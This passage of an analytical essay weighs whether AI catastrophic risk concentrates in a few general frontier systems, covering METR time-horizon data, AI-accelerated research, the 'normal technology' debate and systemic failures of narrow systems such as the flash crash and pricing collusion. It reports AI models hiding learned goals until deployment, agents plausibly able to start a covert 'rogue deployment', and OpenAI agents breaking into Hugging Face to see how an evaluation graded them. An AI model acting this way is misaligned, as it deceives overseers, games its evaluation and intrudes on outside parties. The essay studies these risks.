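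Drexler allows for even superintelligent components and relies on how people arrange them. Some compete to propose plans and others compete to find flaws. They differ in knowledge and role, and the critics keep no memory of earlier rounds. He thinks collusion between them would be fragile under those conditions. So a component could be as intelligent as Soares supposes and still have a bounded job.

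It is much less clear whether the component would keep to its job. Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI can behave as intended throughout training and safety testing despite having learned a different goal, which shows only after deployment. Critics and competitors would help against such a component only if they didn't share its faults.

Soares was also pessimistic because he expected capabilities to generalise abruptly at some point while alignment failed to keep up, and he expected undivided systems to end the world before people using narrow ones could prevent it. If abilities grow more gradually than that, people will have more chances to find faults in the strongest component. But Soares and Drexler both argue about how to handle that component, and neither argument depends on how many fraud-scoring models are in use.

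### How long a task frontier models can finish

As of late 2026, the best evidence on long-horizon ability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and measures each task's length by how long they took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A fraud scorer has no time horizon because it can't attempt the tasks.

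The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

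A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble the work that matters. Most involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

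Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data from inside two developers. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that Naam infers from models' benchmark scores and METR's trend are 33 times as long as what OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as what Google found. This seems a good criticism of its main target, people who extend METR's curve to messy real work, and a plan to escape human control would be that kind of work too.

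These doubts affect when a system might become dangerous much more than which system it would be. Nobody on either side of the dispute thinks that a demand forecaster will become dangerous first. METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). This would be far from a catastrophe, but it requires some ability to plan and some willingness to deceive, and narrow production models have neither.

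### AI that speeds up AI research

General systems may also be widening the gap between themselves and other systems by helping to build their successors. METR staff examined this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

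*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) sets out the main limits of the estimate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much it supports the conclusion. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the following year.

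Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thought the figures showed that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. A few days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

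The argument doesn't imply that these systems already pose catastrophic risk on the scale of the invented example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold. This is consistent with the concentration view, which is about where the risk lies and doesn't require it to be large yet.

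### Few developers today

The closest thing to a count of frontier developers is the list of four companies that gave METR access. That list covers only the companies that took part, and leaves out xAI, for example, and every Chinese developer. By December 2026, the strongest public models came from three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By either count, "a handful" seems a fair description of the number of frontier developers.

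Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that the number of such systems will stay small. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model, so the developer can't withdraw it or control how people use it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. They are further behind the models that leading developers haven't released, which is one reason a count of public models can miss harm that occurs before release.

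A lag of several months can still mean a large difference in ability. Suppose the lag is six months. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the leader's horizon would be about 3.2 times (2^(6/3.6)) as long as the follower's. When the leader could manage tasks of 27 hours, the follower could manage tasks of about 8.5 hours.

### Few when it matters

"Frontier" is a relative term, so it isn't surprising that few companies are near the frontier, however many build advanced AI. Danger, however, presumably depends on an absolute level of ability. If the leader reaches a dangerous level in January and open-weight models follow six months later, there are few dangerous systems until July. After that, anyone with enough hardware can run one, even if still only a few developers are at the frontier. Laws that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them have the same problem,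 since later developers may need less to reach the same level.

Faster research could lengthen or shorten the period in which dangerous systems are few, depending on whether other developers can speed up along with the leader. Suppose the leader doubles its pace for a year while a follower six months behind continues at the old one. Measured at the old pace, the leader makes 24 months of progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from six months to 18. If both double their pace, the follower reaches the leader's starting point in three months instead of six.

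The evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers is thin. METR's figure of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone, against 1.4 when it includes other developers, might suggest a growing lead. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, to remove information that could accelerate other developers, is more suggestive. It implies that Anthropic knows something useful that they don't, and that the advantage could spread to them.

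The risk also depends on what is concentrated. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the development of AI from the provision of AI services and from control over what the AIs do. A few companies could develop all the leading models while millions of customers directed them towards different ends. The essay argues that this would make all the powerful AIs less likely to act together as one misaligned agent. A commenter objected that whoever has the hardware and software can cut everyone else off, and expected developers to do so if progress became very fast. The essay's author replied that companies depend on their customers' money. That reply is weakest for internal deployment, where the developer uses the models itself and already decides what they do.

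Wide access creates its own risk, because customers may build things that the developer wouldn't. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't make a general agent by connecting a planning service to another that carries out plans, and then connecting both to the internet. Shah answered that people could at least look at the plan before anything acted on it. But someone in a hurry might skip that step. If capable planning services are for sale, there could be far more dangerous agents than companies able to train the underlying model.

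How soon the danger arrives may matter more than any of this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that by some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right and dangerous abilities soon follow, the companies that matter are probably the ones already in front, since a newcomer would have little time to catch up. If those abilities take another ten years, today's leading developers will be a poor guide to who has them, although the systems to worry about would still be general.

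## The argument that long-lived older models show AI spreads slowly

Forecasts like the one from Lifland and colleagues are about what happens inside AI companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it matters more how quickly everyone else adapts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take up new tools slowly. Part of their evidence is that old prediction models are still in use. They also conclude that society will have time to deal with the dangers, a separate claim that is much harder to support with the continued use of old models.

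### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that people tend to treat as one when they discuss AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which sometimes happens only after firms reorganise or legislators change the law. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example that runs from language models to AI code editors, then to individuals who make simple apps with them, and finally to extreme personalisation of software.

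A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were common but had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. They had to learn how to do this by experiment, industry by industry.

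Early figures for generative AI show a similar gap between trying a technology and depending on it. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI first released them.

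### Regression models and the Epic sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor use the old models as evidence about work in which mistakes can do serious harm. In an earlier paper they had listed about 50 ways that organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Courts estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, for example, and child-welfare agencies estimate the risk of maltreatment. Most of the tools used decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression, which in its simplest form multiplies each of a few hand-picked facts by a weight and adds up the results. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were rare, and none of the tools used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these fields diffusion lags decades behind innovation.

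They think safety is a major reason, and their main example is a tool that the medical-records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In past records, patients with a prescription had often already been diagnosed, so the model could score well by relying on the doctors' own conclusions. In a working hospital, the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they suspected sepsis, when they would not yet have prescribed anything for it. Someone checking a regression with ten inputs would probably notice this problem, but it is much easier to miss in a complex model with many inputs.

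The case is good evidence that hospitals should be slow to trust complex models, but weaker evidence that they are, since hospitals had installed this one and doctors were receiving its alerts.

The list of 50 applications also doesn't show why the old methods survived. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in many areas, a large part of prediction error comes from chance and can't be removed by greater intelligence. If that is true of predicting crime or maltreatment, a transformer might predict hardly better than a regression, and even agencies that adopt useful technology quickly would have no reason to switch. British financial firms had more to gain from newer methods, and by 2024 gradient boosting accounted for about a third of their AI use cases.

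### Why they expect time to adapt

The conclusion about safety also depends on the premise that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it. If so, every stage between a laboratory result and everyday use gives people a chance to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a more important job.

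Some applications also have to learn from the real world, where developers can't safely hurry. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of better technology, more driving and more data, but it took over two decades because each round put people at risk. Companies that rushed did badly. Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

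Regulators can use the time to add safeguards, as they did when they limited automated trading after the 2010 flash crash, a sudden fall in share prices. Narayanan and Kapoor generally recommend resilience, which includes strengthening whatever a criminal or a faulty AI system might attack. For example, they would rely on email filters and secure browsers to stop AI-written phishing more than on a language model's refusal to write the emails, because the model can't distinguish a persuasive message meant for marketing from one meant for fraud.

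Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument that AI's impact will be slow would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, the two told readers not to treat that as support for their view. The rapid improvement in models since 2025 therefore doesn't refute their argument. A good rebuttal has to show either that adoption is faster than they think or that serious harm doesn't depend on adoption.

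### Old stock and new installations

The number of old models in service is a poor measure of how fast new technology is spreading, because it reflects installations made over many years. Organisations can completely change what they install now while that number barely moves.

Suppose organisations retire 10% of their remaining narrow models each year and replace every one with a general system. After *t* years, the share of the stock that is still narrow is:

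$$S(t)=0.9^t \qquad\qquad S(3)=0.9^3=0.729$$

After three years, 73% of the models in service are still narrow, although nobody has installed a narrow model in that time. Narrow models remain the majority for more than six years and still make up 35% of the stock after ten. A survey taken after the first year would find 90% narrow models, compared with 100% if general systems had made no progress. Voluntary samples and changing definitions could easily cause surveys of AI to miss that difference.

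The example leaves out growth. If organisations start with 100 narrow models and add 20 general systems a year beyond those that replace retired models, they have 73 narrow models and 87 general systems after three years. The narrow share is then 46%, even though the retirement rate is unchanged. Something similar seems to have happened at British financial firms, where generative AI accounted for more than half of systems by 2026 while the number of older kinds probably rose slightly.

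Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that replacing 10% of installed systems a year is what they mean by slow diffusion. That is a good reply about economic effects, because a bank saves nothing from a system it hasn't installed. But the installed systems are then evidence of how long organisations keep them, and they can't show whether a change has started. A survey would have to cover what organisations put into service during the past year to show that.

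General AI can also spread without replacing anything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, makes this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor must hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan just types in the plan. The group regards regression tools as relics of the 2010s, when people expected AI to enter hospitals and courts through purchases of that kind. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative ones.

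The two sides also disagree about how much doctors already depend on chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Given the gap, the two studies presumably counted different things or surveyed very different doctors. The hospital could keep using its old sepsis tool whether or not doctors rely heavily on chatbots, so the tool's survival doesn't help settle the disagreement.

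### Adoption in 2026

American figures from late 2026 mostly fit the slow-diffusion view. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey results showing that a quarter of businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit hadn't risen from 37%. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

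These figures suggest that useful software does not transform businesses as soon as it exists. But the Census figure, like the Cambridge survey's figures, counts firms rather than uses, so it hides a lot of variation. The high rate among computing firms matters more for frontier risk than the national average, because some of those firms build AI.

Consumer products have spread much faster. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Within a month and a half, over 10 million Americans and Canadians had opened accounts, according to a figure from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is under 3% of the two countries' population, but these people did not need an institution's approval to sign up.

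Narayanan and Kapoor answered numbers like this a year earlier, when they wrote that deployment is not diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only about 200 million a year later, because many early users were just curious. Some of the 10 million Muse users have probably stopped using it too. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from early growth. It is less reassuring about safety, since an agent with access to someone's accounts can make mistakes in its first week, whether or not its owner is still using it a year later.

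### Cheaper rewriting and the cost of validation

Companies often keep old software because replacing it would take years of programmers' time, but in 2026 AI agents made some of that work much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

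These are real products, so they are stronger evidence than most demonstrations. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan objected in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to Google's claim that its agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied. Even so, they and their colleagues accepted the mounting evidence that agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

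If adoption is slow partly because rewriting software is expensive, it should now speed up. How much it speeds up depends on the other obstacles. Engineers who rewrite a program can check it by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. But a bank that replaces a fraud scorer with a different kind of model wants better results, not identical ones, and it can't be sure it has them until customers have had time to dispute payments. Epic's sepsis tool passed its internal validation and still failed in hospitals, so faster programming wouldn't have helped.

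Suppose a replacement takes a year to write and another year to validate. If agents cut the writing to two weeks, the project still takes more than half as long as before, and faster programming alone can't bring it below a year. AI may make validation easier too, but some outcomes will still take time to observe.

Unreliability is a related obstacle, because a system that is right on average may still fail unpredictably. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others which proposes that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, since reliability has lagged. A hospital or bank has more reason to care about that difference than a software company that can undo a bad release within minutes, which may partly explain why computing firms adopt AI faster than others.

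### Whether harm has to wait for adoption

All this evidence bears on safety only if serious harm requires wide deployment. Internal deployment is the clearest case where it doesn't. A developer can use a model for its own research the day training ends, without a product, a customer or a regulator's approval, and so skip most of the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI's spread.

The AI Futures Project's main objection was that the adopters who matter most in its scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies know how to use AI, face little regulation and already run their newest models internally, so the reasons for slow adoption in hospitals and courts hardly apply to them. METR's later finding that AI was probably accelerating research at Anthropic suggests that the objection was right, at least about the companies' own use.

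In July 2026 two developers disclosed that their models had harmed, or at least intruded on, outsiders during internal testing. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its pre-release models had caused a security incident that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had reported the week before (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), hundreds of agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI first treated the intrusion as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted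 to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), the company found three incidents in which models got into or interacted with outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the internet available. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Two of the three organisations didn't know about the incidents until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information.

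The two cases support different conclusions about the models. OpenAI's agents sought information they weren't supposed to have, whereas Anthropic's mostly seem to have followed instructions in a place where they shouldn't have been. The rate of three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000, isn't a failure rate for models in general because it depends on how often the internet was available.

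Neither case came close to a catastrophe, and a defender of the slow-diffusion view could say that testing with internet access is a form of deployment. Risk would then still arise from deployment, but it would not have to wait for the model to spread. If running a model once on its developer's computers counts as deploying it, deployment can begin before anyone outside knows the model exists.

The incidents also weaken the paperclip example, in which the robot's owner gives it more responsibility only as it proves itself, so its access grows with people's trust. Hugging Face never chose to trust OpenAI's agents. Gradual permissions limit what an agent can do only if it can't get access without permission.

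### Slow economic change and fast danger

By 2026 some critics accepted the economic argument but rejected the rest of the case. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI's effects on the labour market had been slow, with average economic growth and unemployment below 5%. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, published the same month, similarly allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be "completely right about diffusion", but argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology. It also objects to their comparison with personal computers, because search engines and smartphones took off within years.

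In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption. They wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. In their view, misuse risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether society invests in resilience. They prefer investing in resilience to restricting models because rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, and governments can't stop them by controlling a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

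I think this reply strengthens their position on misuse but removes most of the connection between old models and safety.

If attackers can adopt new AI without the delays that institutions face, the courts' decades of using regression models can't show how long defenders have to prepare. The argument about accidents still depends on adoption, because a tool can't cause accidents in a hospital that hasn't installed it.

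The other gap in the argument is that AI could speed up AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that such self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because most obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, where better technical design can't remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, made this condition part of the main argument. He told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, though he wasn't very worried about that.

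By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had announced a non-profit organisation that will measure both progress towards self-improvement and the pace of diffusion (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and describe alignment as one defence among several. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

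That test is useful evidence that agents can't yet replace a research team. It is weaker evidence against agents speeding up research, because an agent that can't write an acceptable paper alone can still write code and run experiments for people who can. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about well-specified tasks, so both findings could be correct.

Slow institutions also make it harder to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it, and they partly blame the US federal government's rigidity for the failure to invest in defences against AI misuse. A hospital that takes ten years to replace a prediction tool may take just as long to replace insecure software. Evidence that organisations change slowly is therefore also a reason to doubt that they will use the time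 they have to prepare.

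## How interacting narrow systems can fail without a general agent

On the concentration view, a fraud scorer is nearly irrelevant to catastrophic risk because it can't plan or deceive anyone. Some researchers think the long tail of narrow systems still matters because of systemic risk, the risk that interacting parts fail together even though each works as designed. (EU law uses the term differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.) The hypothetical comparison between 100,000 narrow models and one general system mostly left this risk out because its main calculation assumed that the narrow models fail independently.

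Stock markets, petrol stations and the rental market provide good evidence that narrow systems can cause harm together. The evidence that such harm could become catastrophic is much weaker, and most theories of how it could do so depend on AI far more capable than a fraud scorer.

### Feedback, shared errors, proxies and speed

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, for millions of dollars. Eisen worked out on his blog that one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because this seller didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first if anyone ordered. Each round of updates multiplied the prices by about 1.268, and the higher one reached $23,698,655.93.

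Each pass through such a loop multiplies a small change by *g*, so the change dies away when *g* is below 1 and keeps growing when *g* is above 1. Here *g* was the product of the multipliers in the two rules, so neither seller could have found the problem by testing only its own software.

Models can also fail together without reacting to each other, because they come from the same vendor, learned from similar data or rely on the same customer habits. When the pandemic changed what people bought in early 2020, Will Douglas Heaven reported in *MIT Technology Review* that it disrupted software for stock control, fraud detection and marketing. Suppose that each of *n* models fails in a given year with probability *p*, and that any two failures have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the share that fails is:

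$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share failing})=p(1-p)\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

With 10,000 models and a 1% failure rate, the share that fails typically varies by about 0.1 percentage points if failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, it varies by about 3 points, so a bad year can bring several times the usual number of failures. Adding more models shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so it does not reduce the shared part of the risk.

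Another problem arises when developers optimise a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for what they want. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software used predicted medical costs as a proxy for how ill patients were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the software underrated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs well, so checking its predictions against costs would not have exposed the error. Finding it required records of patients' health.

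Speed makes all these problems harder to stop. Software that acts once a millisecond takes 300,000 actions in the five minutes a person might need to notice a fault and switch the software off.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to hedge shares it owned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official inquiry by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the two US market regulators. The inquiry found that the company's software aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

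High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts. But these firms avoid holding many contracts, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000, less than a tenth of the planned sale. When such traders pass contracts among themselves, volume rises even if no long-term buyer has appeared, and selling 9% of a higher volume means selling faster. This is the same kind of loop as the one between the booksellers, although here other investors could break it by buying.

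Arbitrage traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. By 2:45:28, standing buy orders for E-minis had fallen below 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

Prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348. Across more than 300 securities, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that some shares traded for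 a penny or for $100,000, though more than 98% of the shares traded stayed within 10% of their 2:40 value.

The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price by 3:08. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, which involved 286 securities by the SEC's count.

The large sale can't be the whole explanation. According to an SEC speech, the company sold half its contracts after 2:45, while the E-mini was recovering. It sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes and the remaining 40,000 in about six, so it sold more than twice as fast while prices rose. The market could evidently absorb the selling when there were enough buyers. US prosecutors later also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he meant to cancel.

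Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern during the crash. Testing those programs on an ordinary day would therefore have given little reason to expect anything unusual from them. But the selling program followed a simple rule and needed no machine learning, so the crash is evidence about connected automation in general more than about AI.

Regulators responded with circuit breakers. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) describes a pilot rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved by 10% or more within five minutes. About 30 of those stocks had fallen that fast on 6 May. The rule didn't cover every market, and a "flash rally" hit US government bonds in October 2014, according to an article on an LSE blog.

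### Simulated sellers that learn to keep prices high

The flash crash was obvious within minutes. Pricing software could do harm that is much harder to notice, because customers may never learn what they would have paid in a competitive market.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this by letting simulated sellers set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time passes. After each round, the seller updates one entry:

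$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price charged, *π* is the profit just earned and *s′* is the next situation. The learning rate *α* sets how much the new result counts, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, two sellers chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged. That gives 225 situations (15 × 15) and a table of 3,375 entries, which makes these sellers very narrow learning systems.

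The researchers measured the result as a profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

The profit gain measures how far the average profit after learning, $\bar{\pi}$, rises from the competitive profit, $\pi^N$, toward the profit under monopoly pricing, $\pi^M$. If a seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly pricing, a gain of 85% means it earns $185. With two sellers, the gain ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on the learning settings. At one representative setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

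To test whether the high prices just meant that the sellers had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other dropped to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. This retaliation made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers greatly reduced the weight the sellers gave to future profit, the sellers' profit gain fell to 16%, not far above the 12% that rounding to the available prices could produce. One would expect this if the threat of retaliation was holding prices up, although nobody had programmed the sellers to collude and they could not communicate.

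In later simulations, Q-learning sellers could also keep profits above the competitive level when demand varied (*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, 2025).

The main reason for doubt is that learning was slow. With settings in the middle of the range, the simulated sellers needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), by the economic research institutes ZEW and DICE, reports that German petrol stations changed prices more than 20 times a day before a 2026 reform. At 20 changes a day, 850,000 rounds would take about 116 years. However, companies could first train software on old data or in simulations, and the simulated sellers began raising prices long before they settled down. Still, the experiment shows that simple software can learn to collude but doesn't establish that commercial pricing software has done so.

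### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers therefore inferred adoption from abrupt changes in four measures: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met that test, and most of the changes happened in mid-2017.

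Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may push all its stations to use the technology. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarises the study, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had.

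The differences between markets are more informative than the average. Margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors, and in markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. If the software only helped each station predict demand better, a local monopolist should have gained too. Adopters in fully automated markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow a rise, which resembles the retaliation in the simulations. But the researchers could only infer which stations used the software, and they didn't know whether rivals had bought the same product. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms.

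These are percentages of the margin, which is a small part of the price at the pump. If a station had been earning 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise in its margin would cost drivers about 3 cents more a litre. Across a country that is a substantial sum, but it is far from a catastrophe.

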